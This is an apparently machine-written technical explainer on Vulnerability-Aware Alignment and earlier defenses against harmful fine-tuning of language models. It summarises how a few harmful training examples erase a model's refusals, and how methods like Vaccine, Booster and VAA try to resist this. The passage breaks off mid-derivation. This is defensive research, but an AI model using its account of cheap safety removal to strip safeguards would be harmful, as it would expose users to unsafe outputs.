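# Vulnerability-Aware Alignment: training language models so that safety survives harmful fine-tuning

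## Harmful fine-tuning and the defenses that came before VAA

Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) is a safety training method for large language models, meant to make a model's refusals survive later training on harmful data. Chen, Han and colleagues presented it in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They start from the finding that a model forgets some safety examples more easily than others, and they train it to retain the fragile ones about as well as the rest.

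### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers first train a chat model on a very large body of text. They then put it through an *alignment stage*, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests while staying useful for ordinary ones. The *alignment data* for this stage pairs each potentially malicious prompt with a safe response. Afterward, somebody else often *fine-tunes* the model. For example, a company that wants a support chatbot might train it a little further on examples of its own task.

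The simplest way to do either kind of training is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The trainer takes prompts $x_i$ with the responses $y_i$ that the model should give, and adjusts the model's weights $w$ to make those responses more probable. The *loss* measures how far the model still has to go:

$$\mathcal L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss falls towards zero as the model gives the target responses a higher probability. The *gradient* $\nabla\mathcal L(w)$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(w_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Nothing in this procedure protects what the model learned earlier, so the model can lose its tendency to refuse if the new examples push the weights that way.

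*Harmful fine-tuning* is further training of a safety-trained model on data that includes harmful examples, which weakens its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on at most a hundred harmful examples. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, with GPT-4 grading the answers. Most of the safety training was gone, although developers had used thousands or millions of examples for it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost less than 20 cents.

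Qi and colleagues also saw safety drop, by a smaller amount, after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, so fine-tuning can weaken safety even when no one intends harm. They offer two possible reasons. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while they learn new ones. The other is a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless.

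Findings differ on how generally fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) reports that purely benign data did little damage in the three datasets tested. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) again found that benign samples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models, and *GradShield* (2026) cites a large body of evidence to the same effect. The kind of data probably matters. Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to comply with any instruction, which may weaken refusal more than teaching it to classify movie reviews as positive or negative.

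### Who controls the later training

Harmful fine-tuning can happen through a provider's fine-tuning service or on released weights. With a service, the user uploads a dataset, the provider runs the training, and the user can query the resulting model but not see its weights. The provider can screen the data, change the training procedure, or repair the model afterwards. With released weights, anyone can download the model and train it however they like, so the provider can only act before release.

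Most of the defenses below come from papers about fine-tuning services, and those papers usually name OpenAI's as the standard example. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Google Cloud still documents supervised fine-tuning for its Gemini models, but OpenAI's change makes fine-tuning of released weights a larger part of the problem than the 2024 papers suggest.

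Papers in this literature use much the same threat model. A user submits $n$ examples, of which a share $p$, the *harmful ratio*, are harmful and the rest belong to a legitimate task. Researchers assume that the provider cannot reliably separate the two and that it has its own alignment data. Typical experiments set $p$ between 5% and 20%. Huang and colleagues argue that higher ratios are less common in practice because ordinary screening catches them more easily.

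Experiments in this area commonly report a harmful score and fine-tuning accuracy. The *harmful score* is the percentage of a model's answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier labels harmful, so lower is better. The classifier is usually a moderation model released with BeaverTails, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers that also supplies much of the training data in these experiments. *Fine-tuning accuracy* is the model's performance on the user's own task after fine-tuning, so higher is better. Common tasks are SST-2 (the sentiment of movie reviews), AG News (news topics), GSM8K (school math problems) and AlpacaEval (following instructions).

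A defense has to do well on both safety and task accuracy, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has become less safe. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lisa* that as little as 5% harmful data raised an undefended model's harmful score by more than 15 points, while its accuracy on the user's task stayed about the same. The harmful score also warrants some caution because it depends on one classifier and one set of prompts, and *GradShield* cites evidence that seemingly minor evaluation choices change measured safety a good deal.

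When comparing results, it also matters whether a study used full-parameter fine-tuning or LoRA. *Full-parameter fine-tuning* updates every weight. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality. Huang and colleagues used LoRA because their resources were limited, and much of the later work did the same. Chen and colleagues chose full-parameter training as a worst case, reasoning that updating every weight may amplify harmful behavior.

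### Before, during or after

A provider can step in at the alignment stage, during the user's fine-tuning, or once that fine-tuning has finished.

Lisa works during fine-tuning. The provider alternates between two kinds of training, spending some steps on its alignment data and some on the user's data, so that the model keeps rehearsing its refusals while it learns the new task. In early trials Huang and colleagues saw this break down when they gave the alignment data too few steps. The weights drifted too far between one switch and the next. So they added a penalty on the distance from the last switching point:

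$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\ \mathcal L_{\text{align}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\ \mathcal L_{\text{user}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on the alignment data, $\mathcal L_{\text{user}}$ is the loss on the user's data, and $\rho$ sets how strongly each round is kept close to the previous one. The extra alignment steps add computation, and the provider must repeat them for every user.

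Antidote waits until the damage is done. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, take the fine-tuned model, run a set of harmful examples $D$ through it, and score each weight $w_j$ by its size times the strength of the signal $X_j$ that reaches it:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Antidote sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, by default the top 20%, since these matter most for producing harmful text. For the math task, the researchers lowered the share to 5%, presumably because the model needs many of the same weights for arithmetic.

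Huang and colleagues developed Antidote because both earlier kinds of defense became less effective when the user's fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and more epochs (passes over the data). A provider cannot simply forbid such settings, because some tasks need them to reach good accuracy. Antidote prunes harmful weights after fine-tuning, so it does not depend on how those weights arose.

Much of the effort went into the alignment stage mainly because defending there is cheaper. A provider with thousands of users has to run Lisa or Antidote thousands of times, but it hardens the base model only once. Alignment-stage defenses also leave the fine-tuning interface unchanged and add no computation when people use the model. For released weights, they are the only option, because the provider cannot make whoever fine-tunes the model run Lisa. The drawback is that the defender has to prepare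 for an attack without seeing it, and each of the 2024 methods relies on a different guess about what that attack will do to the model.

### Disturbing the model's internal representations

Vaccine, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, is based on how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's *hidden embeddings*, the vectors of numbers that each attention layer passes on. Huang and colleagues fed the same alignment examples to a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and found that these vectors moved further when the harmful ratio was higher. They named this movement *harmful embedding drift*. If a layer computes $Wx$ and fine-tuning adds $\tilde W$ to its weights, the layer now computes $Wx + \tilde W x$, and the drift is the extra term $\tilde W x$.

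Their remedy is to practise with artificial drift during the alignment stage. They add a perturbation $\epsilon_k$ to the embedding at every layer $k$, choose it to hurt as much as possible, and train the weights to keep the loss low regardless:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w,\epsilon;\,x_i,y_i)$$

The bound $\rho$ limits the total size of the perturbation over all layers. Finding the exact worst case would be expensive, so they approximate the loss by a straight line around the current embeddings. The worst perturbation then points along the gradient:

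$$\epsilon_k^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_k}\mathcal L}{\lVert\nabla_{(e_1,\dots,e_K)}\mathcal L\rVert}$$

where $e_k$ is the embedding at layer $k$ and $K$ is the number of layers. Each training step therefore takes two passes through the model. One pass finds the perturbation; the other computes the weight update with the perturbation in place. That roughly doubles the training time. Random noise would be cheaper, but in their comparison it never beat the gradient-based version on safety and accuracy together. A larger $\rho$ buys more safety at the expense of the user's task.

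Vaccine needs only alignment data and no knowledge of the user's data. It assumes that real drift resembles a worst-case perturbation of the embeddings, bounded in size. Drift and the loss of safety rise together and at roughly the same point in training, which suggests that drift causes the loss, but Huang and colleagues themselves call the link a conjecture. A follow-up, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), perturbs only selected layers, mainly to save memory.

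Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise for a more hostile setting, in which the attacker holds the weights and trains them directly on harmful data without going through a provider. No defense can stop such an attacker forever, so they count a defense as successful if the attack would take more training steps than the attacker's compute budget allows. A good defense should also preserve the model's ordinary abilities, resist harmful examples that were not used to train it, and allow fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

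They cite evidence that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful knowledge or routes around it, and leaves it in place. That would explain why a few examples can bring it back. RepNoise tries to remove the knowledge itself, with a loss in three parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the ordinary loss on harmless examples, and keeps the model competent. The term $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the loss on harmful examples. It carries a minus sign, so training pushes it up and makes harmful answers less likely. On its own this works badly, because the model's outputs change while its inner layers still hold all the information that an attacker needs to restore them. Hence the noise term,

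$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z\mid X)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

where $Z$ stands for the model's internal representations of a harmful text $X$, and KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Driving it to zero would make the representations of harmful text look like pure Gaussian noise, with nothing left in them about the text. In practice the researchers replace KL with maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that compares two sets of samples directly, and apply it layer by layer.

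RepNoise thus needs harmful examples with harmful answers as well as harmless data. The defender must also anticipate the general kind of harm in the attacker's data, though not the specific examples, because Rosati and colleagues claim protection only against attacks whose data come from the same distribution as the harmful examples used in the defense.

### Making harmful data slow to learn

In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), from the Georgia Tech group that built Vaccine, thought each of these methods had a weakness. Vaccine doesn't use harmful data, and harmful fine-tuning can, under some conditions, reshape the representations that RepNoise has scrambled. When they fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful data, its loss dropped fast on both that data and harmful data it had never seen. Fine-tuning on movie reviews had no such effect. They call a step along the harmful gradient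 a *harmful perturbation*, and they tried to make each such step lower the harmful loss by less.

Booster adds a penalty to the alignment loss:

$$\min_w\ \mathcal L_{\text{align}}(w) + \lambda\left[\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(w) - \mathcal L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(w)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The bracket measures how much one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, of fixed length $\alpha$, would reduce the loss on harmful data. A large reduction means that an attacker would make quick progress from the current weights, so training makes the reduction smaller. For a short step, the reduction is close to $\alpha$ times the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster in effect looks for weights where that gradient is small.

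An exact update would need second derivatives, which are very expensive for a model of this size. Huang and colleagues treat that factor as a constant, which leaves

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\Big[\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(w_t) + \lambda\big(\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(w_t) - \nabla\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(w_t')\big)\Big]$$

with $w_t'$ the weights after the simulated step. That makes three passes per update: one over alignment data, and two over harmful data, before and after the step.

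Booster needs both alignment data and harmful data, with 5,000 examples of each in the original experiments. It simulates a user's fine-tuning with a single step, though real fine-tuning takes hundreds. The test conditions also favored Booster, because the provider's harmful examples differed from the user's but came from the same distribution. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports that alignment-stage defenses did substantially worse on both safety and accuracy when the two sets of harmful data followed different distributions, and attributes this to overfitting to the provider's examples. The paper promotes a competing defense, so its comparison is hardly neutral, but such overfitting is plausible for any method that learns what harm looks like from a fixed sample. Huang and colleagues themselves note that other researchers had already broken RepNoise and a related defense in some attack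 settings, and they expected more such cases.

These three methods date from 2024. In *Antibody* (ICLR 2026), Nguyen, Le and colleagues object that an alignment-stage defense is static and cannot react if the user trains for a long time or at a high learning rate. Their method keeps a version of Booster and adds a second defense during fine-tuning.

At the alignment stage, Antibody looks for weights in a flat region of the harmful loss, where no nearby point has a much lower loss. The measure of sharpness is

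$$\mathcal L_{\text{sharp}}(w) = \mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(w) - \min_{\lVert w'-w\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(w')$$

The researchers estimate the minimum with a single normalized gradient step, which gives the same quantity as the bracketed term in Booster. Antibody differs in the weight $\lambda$ on the penalty, which it recomputes at every update and sets to zero whenever the ordinary alignment step already flattens the loss enough. Nguyen and colleagues point out that with a constant $\lambda$, the update rule reduces to Booster's.

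Then, while the user's data are going in, Antibody gives each example its own weight. It compares how probable the model finds the user's target answer $y_i$ with how probable it finds a stock refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log\frac{p_w(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_w(y_r\mid x_i)}$$

A safety-trained model should favor the refusal when the prompt is harmful, so harmful examples get low scores. A softmax turns the scores in a batch into positive weights that add up to one, which lets the benign examples dominate the update. The scheme depends on the model continuing to score examples correctly as fine-tuning changes it. To make this more reliable, the researchers add another term at the alignment stage that trains the model to keep refusing even after a simulated harmful fine-tuning step. The weighting works only where the provider runs the fine-tuning, because someone who has downloaded the model can leave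 it out.

Work confined to the alignment stage also continues. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a November 2026 workshop paper, combines Vaccine's perturbation of the embeddings with Booster's damping of the harmful gradient.

### One average for all the safety examples

These methods all treat their safety examples alike. Vaccine minimizes a plain average over the alignment data, as do Booster and Antibody in $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$, and RepNoise averages over its harmless examples. Antibody distinguishes between examples only in the data that the user uploads. An average loss can be low even when the model's safe behavior is fragile on a minority of examples. If that behavior is robust on 90 of 100 safety examples and fragile on the other ten, the overall loss will barely reflect the difference, and harmful fine-tuning may undo the safe behavior on those ten within a few steps.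 Chen and colleagues argue that earlier alignment-stage methods had never checked whether the alignment data contain such a minority.

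## How VAA finds the safety examples a model forgets

In VAA, the provider first does a harmful fine-tuning run of its own to see which safety examples the model forgets. It then does the real safety training with those examples labeled.

### The trial fine-tuning run

Chen and colleagues start with a model already aligned on 2,000 safe examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails. They then fine-tune it on Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset, with 10% harmful data mixed in. A real provider doesn't know what its users will upload, so Alpaca stands in for the unknown task.

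At $T$ points during this *trial fine-tuning run*, they give the model the prompts from the alignment data again and check whether each answer is still safe. $\mathrm{HS}_i^t$ is 1 if the answer to example $i$ is harmful at test $t$, and 0 if it is safe. $\mathrm{HS}_i^0$ is the same verdict before the run begins. For each example they then compute

$$\mathrm{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb I\big(\mathrm{HS}_i^t > \mathrm{HS}_i^0\big)$$

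where $\mathbb I$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A test therefore adds to the count only if the model answered safely at the start and answers harmfully now.

Suppose an example starts out safe and the next five tests come out safe, harmful, harmful, safe, harmful. Its ForgotNum is 3. In their text, Chen and colleagues describe the count as the number of switches from safe to harmful, which would be 2 here. The discrepancy doesn't affect the grouping, which depends only on whether the count is above zero. If it is, the example is a *forgotten example* and goes into the *vulnerable group*, no matter how many tests it failed. All other examples form the *invulnerable group*.

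### Earlier research on forgetting

The idea of tracking forgetting example by example is older than VAA. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) followed image classifiers through training and recorded a forgetting event whenever a network classified a training image correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. They called an image unforgettable if the network learned it and never forgot it.

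On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images were unforgettable in all five runs with different random seeds, compared with 31.3% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. The number of forgetting events per image had a correlation of 0.89 between seeds, so forgetting depended mostly on the image rather than the seed.

Toneva and colleagues trained their networks on the same images throughout, whereas in VAA's trial run the model stops training on the safety examples and moves on to other data. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) is closer to VAA's setup. Its researchers trained a model on one part of a dataset, then on another part, and recorded which examples from the first part the model forgot. In an artificial dataset, the model forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, but it remembered complex ones. Chen and colleagues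 cite neither study, but both are relevant to what their vulnerable group might contain.

### Evidence that forgetting is uneven

Before building the method, Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning repeatedly makes a model forget the same examples. They fine-tuned an aligned model on SST-2, a movie-review task, with 0%, 10% and 20% harmful data. The model forgot roughly twice as many alignment examples at 10% and 20% as it did at 0%.

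To measure the overlap, they compare the sets of forgotten examples $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ from the three runs. If $C$ is the set of examples that appear in all three, and $N$ is the total number of alignment examples, their two measures are

$$\mathrm{CommonForgot} = \frac{|C|}{N}$$

$$\mathrm{CommonForgotRatio} = \frac{|C|}{\min_k |A_k|}$$

CommonForgot is the share of all alignment examples that the model forgets in all three runs. CommonForgotRatio divides the number of these shared examples by the number forgotten in the run with the fewest forgotten examples, so it reaches 100% when the model also forgets all of that run's forgotten examples in the other two runs.

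Suppose a model forgets 300, 600 and 620 of 2,000 alignment examples in three runs, and 240 examples are forgotten in all three. CommonForgot is 240/2,000, or 12%, and CommonForgotRatio is 240/300, or 80%. If the three sets were independent, they would share only about $2{,}000 \times 0.15 \times 0.30 \times 0.31 \approx 28$ examples, for a ratio of about 9%. An overlap of 240 would therefore be strong evidence that some examples are more fragile than others.

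But the ratio means little without the sizes of the sets. If two of the runs had each broken 1,800 of the 2,000 examples, we would expect a ratio of 81% by chance alone.

Chen and colleagues report a high ratio across the three SST-2 runs and conclude that certain examples are vulnerable however much harmful data the user adds. That is true of a core of examples, but forgetting roughly doubled once they added harmful data, so at least about half of the examples forgotten at 10% or 20% harmful data must have been retained in the benign run. Which examples count as vulnerable therefore depends quite a lot on how much harmful data the trial run contains.

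They then held the harmful ratio at 10% and compared three tasks, SST-2, GSM8K and AG News, with different harmful examples in each. The sets of forgotten examples again overlapped substantially. VAA relies on this overlap, because a trial run on Alpaca is useful only if it makes the model forget largely the same examples as a user's unknown task will.

To learn why some examples break more easily, Chen and colleagues looked at the *loss landscape* of each group, meaning how the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. The loss on vulnerable examples was more sensitive to such movement. All fine-tuning moves the weights, so it makes sense that these examples would fail first. The finding partly follows from the grouping, since the researchers had classed examples as vulnerable because a change in the weights broke them. Still, it suggests that making the loss on those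 examples less sensitive could help.

### Using Llama's groups to train Qwen

Chen and colleagues also used the group labels from a trial run on a Llama model to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, without a new trial run. After five epochs of harmful fine-tuning, the Qwen model trained with VAA had a harmful score of 22.11, compared with 29.48 for Vaccine, the next best method, and 33.07 for plain supervised fine-tuning. VAA also had the lowest score after every earlier epoch, although it led Booster by only about two points after the first.

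The experiment supports the claim that groups found on Llama are useful for training Qwen. Chen and colleagues also see it as strong support for the broader hypothesis that the same examples are vulnerable across model architectures. But they did not run the trial on Qwen and compare its list with Llama's, so the two lists might overlap heavily or only in part. They also didn't train Qwen without groups. Leaving the groups out made VAA clearly less safe on Llama, but on Qwen some of the gain may come from VAA's weight perturbations rather than from the grouping.

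Toneva and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They compared a small convolutional network directly with the larger ResNet18 and found reasonably strong agreement on which images were unforgettable. They also used ResNet18's ranking to discard 30% of the training images for another network, WideResNet, which still performed almost as well as it did with the full set. The missing comparison for VAA would take one more trial run.

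### Problems with the definition

ForgotNum misses safety examples that the model never learned. If the model already answers an example harmfully before the trial run starts, $\mathrm{HS}_i^0$ is 1 and no later value can exceed it, so the count stays at zero and VAA labels the example invulnerable. Toneva and colleagues instead ranked images that their network never learned as the most forgotten. VAA may have few such cases, since the model trains on only 2,000 examples for several epochs, but Chen and colleagues do not say how many they found.

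The grouping also depends on how many times each example is tested. Suppose an example is basically robust, but each test has a 2% chance that the model gives an odd answer or the classifier misjudges a good one. If these errors are independent, the example has about a 10% chance of being put in the vulnerable group after five tests, and about a 64% chance after fifty. Chen and colleagues don't state how many tests they ran.

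*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found this wavering in language models trained on reasoning problems. Across eight checkpoints saved during training, answers flipped back and forth between right and wrong. On average, up to a quarter of the questions in a benchmark were solved at some checkpoint but answered wrong at the end.

Measures of forgetting can be corrected for chance. Toneva and colleagues reran their analysis with shuffled gradients, so that the network changed at random instead of learning, and found that chance produced at most two forgetting events per image and usually less than one. That is harmless when ranking images by how often the network forgets them, but with a threshold of zero, a single chance event is enough to count an example as forgotten. For multiple-choice tests, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025)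 estimates how many answers would go from right to wrong through lucky guessing alone and subtracts them. VAA has no such correction, but it seems to tolerate some mistakes, since deliberately swapping a tenth of the examples between the groups did only moderate damage.

A bigger gap is that Chen and colleagues don't say whether the vulnerable examples concern particular kinds of harm, have unusually long answers, or refuse in an unusual way. They suggest only that these examples are underrepresented in the alignment data and that the model learns them less well.

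Models forget examples for different reasons. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the network forgot the mislabeled images most. They also found signs that some of the most forgotten images made the classifier worse. Extra training on a forgotten safety example is sensible if the example covers a rare type of request, but could do harm if its supposedly safe answer is poor. BeaverTails sorts its examples into 14 categories of harm, so it should be fairly easy to check whether the forgotten ones cluster in a few of them.

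Chen and colleagues call their partition relatively simple and count its reliance on a trial run as a limitation. They propose placing examples on a continuous scale of vulnerability, based for instance on the model's uncertainty or on measures of factual accuracy, which would remove the need for a trial run. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) already measures forgetting on a continuous scale, using the rise in an example's log perplexity (roughly, how unlikely the text is under the model) after fine-tuning. That would distinguish slightly forgotten answers from badly forgotten ones, but it still requires fine-tuning the model first.

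### Other ways to choose safety examples

Two papers from October 2025 also try to work out which safety examples matter most, and neither looks for forgotten ones.

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, train a selector that ranks the alignment data and keeps the best part. (Li Shen is an author of both Pharmacist and VAA.) The selector holds a score $v_i$ for each example, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $\gamma_i(v)$. It learns the scores by solving

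$$\min_v\ \mathcal L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(v) - \alpha\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(w^*(v))\big),\qquad w^*(v) = \arg\min_w\sum_i\gamma_i(v)\,\ell_i(w)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on alignment example $i$. The right-hand part trains a model on the weighted examples, which Liu and colleagues approximate with a single step. The left-hand part simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning on that model and measures the loss on a separate set of 200 safe answers. An example thus ranks high if training on it helps the model stay safe *on other prompts* after an attack. VAA asks whether the model keeps its safe answer to the example itself, and those need not be the same examples.

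Liu and colleagues used Pharmacist to select 5,000 of 11,604 examples. With plain supervised fine-tuning at the alignment stage and GSM8K as the user's task, the average harmful score across five harmful ratios was 61.58 with the selected examples, 62.08 with all the data, and 65.12 with 5,000 random examples. The half-point improvement over the full dataset is probably noise, because changing the number of validation and harmful examples in the selector moved the score by up to 2.5 points. The improvement over random selection is more convincing. Alignment training took 1.28 hours instead of 3.03, after a one-time selection step that took 3.87 hours.

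The selected data worked better than the full dataset with the RepNoise and Targeted Vaccine defenses, but worse with Booster and the original Vaccine. So discarding more than half of the safety data sometimes weakens a defense. VAA avoids this by keeping every example and changing how much training emphasizes each group. Liu and colleagues did not test against VAA, and their scores are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' because Liu's team used LoRA and a different amount of alignment data.

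In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) choose safety examples to mix into the user's data. Their method works during fine-tuning, so the provider must control that step. They sort candidates by whether the request is harmful and whether the response refuses it. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests protected the model best. Their *behavior-aware sampling* therefore picks these refusals, and its main version spreads them evenly across categories of harm.

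They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 benign Alpaca examples and graded its answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). With no safety data, the average score was 2.37. Adding 150 random safety examples lowered it to 1.48, and adding 150 selected ones lowered it to 1.19. With 1,000 examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.57 for random and 0.53 for selected, so careful selection helps mainly when the provider can add only a few. The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data, but that result came from adding 100 examples to 20,000, which is 0.5%.

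More safety data also made the model refuse harmless requests more often, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, so providers have a reason to choose a small set well. Another advantage of Pham and colleagues' criteria is that a person can read an example and see why it qualified, which isn't possible with VAA's forgetting count.

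## How VAA trains on the two groups

After the trial run sorts the alignment data into a vulnerable and an invulnerable group, VAA changes plain supervised fine-tuning by adjusting how often it samples each group and by training the model to keep its safe answers when its weights shift.

### Why an average neglects the smaller group

If $\ell_V$ and $\ell_I$ are the average losses on the vulnerable and invulnerable groups, and $s$ is the vulnerable share of the data, plain training minimizes

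$$\mathcal L(w) = s\,\ell_V(w) + (1-s)\,\ell_I(w)$$

Each group contributes to the gradient in proportion to its size. If 300 of 2,000 examples are vulnerable, they carry 15% of the weight in an average update. When the two groups' gradients differ, the update mostly follows the larger group's. Chen and colleagues blame uneven forgetting on this imbalance. They report that the invulnerable group is much larger but don't give sizes.

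VAA replaces the average with *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the problem in two equivalent ways:

$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \ell_g(w) \;=\; \min_w\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_g\,\ell_g(w)$$

Here $q$ is a set of non-negative group weights that add up to one. The two forms are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The second form is a minimax problem, in which one procedure adjusts $q$ to raise the sum while training adjusts $w$ to lower it.

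Group DRO can fail when a model already fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, which they divided into four groups by hair color and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, and group DRO did no better on that group. Both models had fitted the training images almost perfectly, so no group had much loss left to rebalance. When the researchers stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% on the worst group, against 25.0% for ordinary training.

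VAA could run into the same problem. By definition, the aligned model answers every vulnerable example safely before the trial run, so its loss on those examples may already be low. It answers them unsafely only after its weights change. VAA therefore applies group DRO to a loss that accounts for such changes.

### Adding a shift in the weights

For each group $g$, Chen and colleagues define the objective

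$$f_g(w) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_g(w) + \lambda\,\ell_g(w+\epsilon_g)$$

where the *weight perturbation* $\epsilon_g$ is a small change to the model's parameters, chosen to raise that group's loss as much as possible. They increase $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them under perturbation.

Suppose both groups have an ordinary loss of 0.2, but a perturbation of the same size raises the invulnerable group's loss to 0.3 and the vulnerable group's to 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.5$, their objectives are 0.25 and 0.55, respectively. Group DRO therefore gives the vulnerable group more weight, even though the ordinary losses are equal.

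The perturbation comes from *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to help networks perform better on new data, by looking for weights with low loss throughout their neighborhood. The same straight-line approximation that Vaccine uses for hidden embeddings gives the worst change in the weights of length $\alpha$:

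$$\epsilon_g = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla\ell_g(w)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_g(w)\rVert}$$

Putting this $\epsilon_g$ back into the objective gives approximately

$$f_g(w) \approx \ell_g(w) + \lambda\alpha\,\lVert\nabla\ell_g(w)\rVert$$

VAA thus penalizes a steep loss on safe answers, whereas Booster penalizes a steep loss on harmful ones.

To train on the perturbed loss, SAM temporarily moves the weights to $w+\epsilon_g$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Like Booster, it leaves out second derivatives, but each perturbed step still takes two backward passes.

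How well a defense works can depend heavily on the size of its perturbation. When Huang and colleagues varied Booster's simulated step, the harmful score was 4.70 at a length of 0.01, 8.30 at 0.1 and 72.40 at 0.5, compared with 31.80 with no simulated step. VAA perturbs in a different direction, so these values don't carry over, but its $\alpha$ may need similarly careful tuning. Chen and colleagues' paper gives no value for $\alpha$ or for the sampler's step size, so anyone reproducing VAA has to look for them in the released code or tune them.

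### One training step

Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts with a probability of 0.5 for each group and then repeats five operations:

1. Draw a group $g$ with probability $q_g$, and draw training examples from it.
2. Compute the perturbation $\epsilon_g$ from the gradient on those examples.
3. Compute the objective $f_g$ and divide it by the group's probability, which gives the reward $r_g = f_g/q_g$.
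4. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q r_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is the sampler's step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. Update the model with the gradient of $f_g$.

The reward and the probability update follow EXP3, an algorithm for repeatedly choosing among slot machines when the player sees only the payout of the machine just played. In VAA, the groups correspond to the machines, and a high loss counts as a high payout. Dividing by $q_g$ corrects for unequal sampling. A group with a probability of 0.2 is sampled a fifth of the time, and its reward is then five times its objective $f_g$, so its average reward over all steps is $f_g$.

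With a step size of 0.1, if the first draw is the vulnerable group and its objective is 2.0, its reward is $2.0/0.5 = 4$ and its weight grows from 0.5 to $0.5\,e^{0.4} \approx 0.746$. After rescaling, its probability is $0.746/1.246 \approx 0.60$. If the second draw is the invulnerable group, which now has a probability of about 0.40, and its objective is 0.5, its reward is about 1.25. Its weight grows to about 0.455, and the vulnerable group's probability falls to about 0.57.

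Any group gains probability when the sampler draws it, even an easy one, so the harder group comes out ahead only on average. With the objectives held fixed, the expected change per step in the log-odds of drawing the vulnerable group is

$$\mathbb E\left[\Delta\log\frac{q_V}{q_I}\right] = \eta_q\,(f_V - f_I)$$

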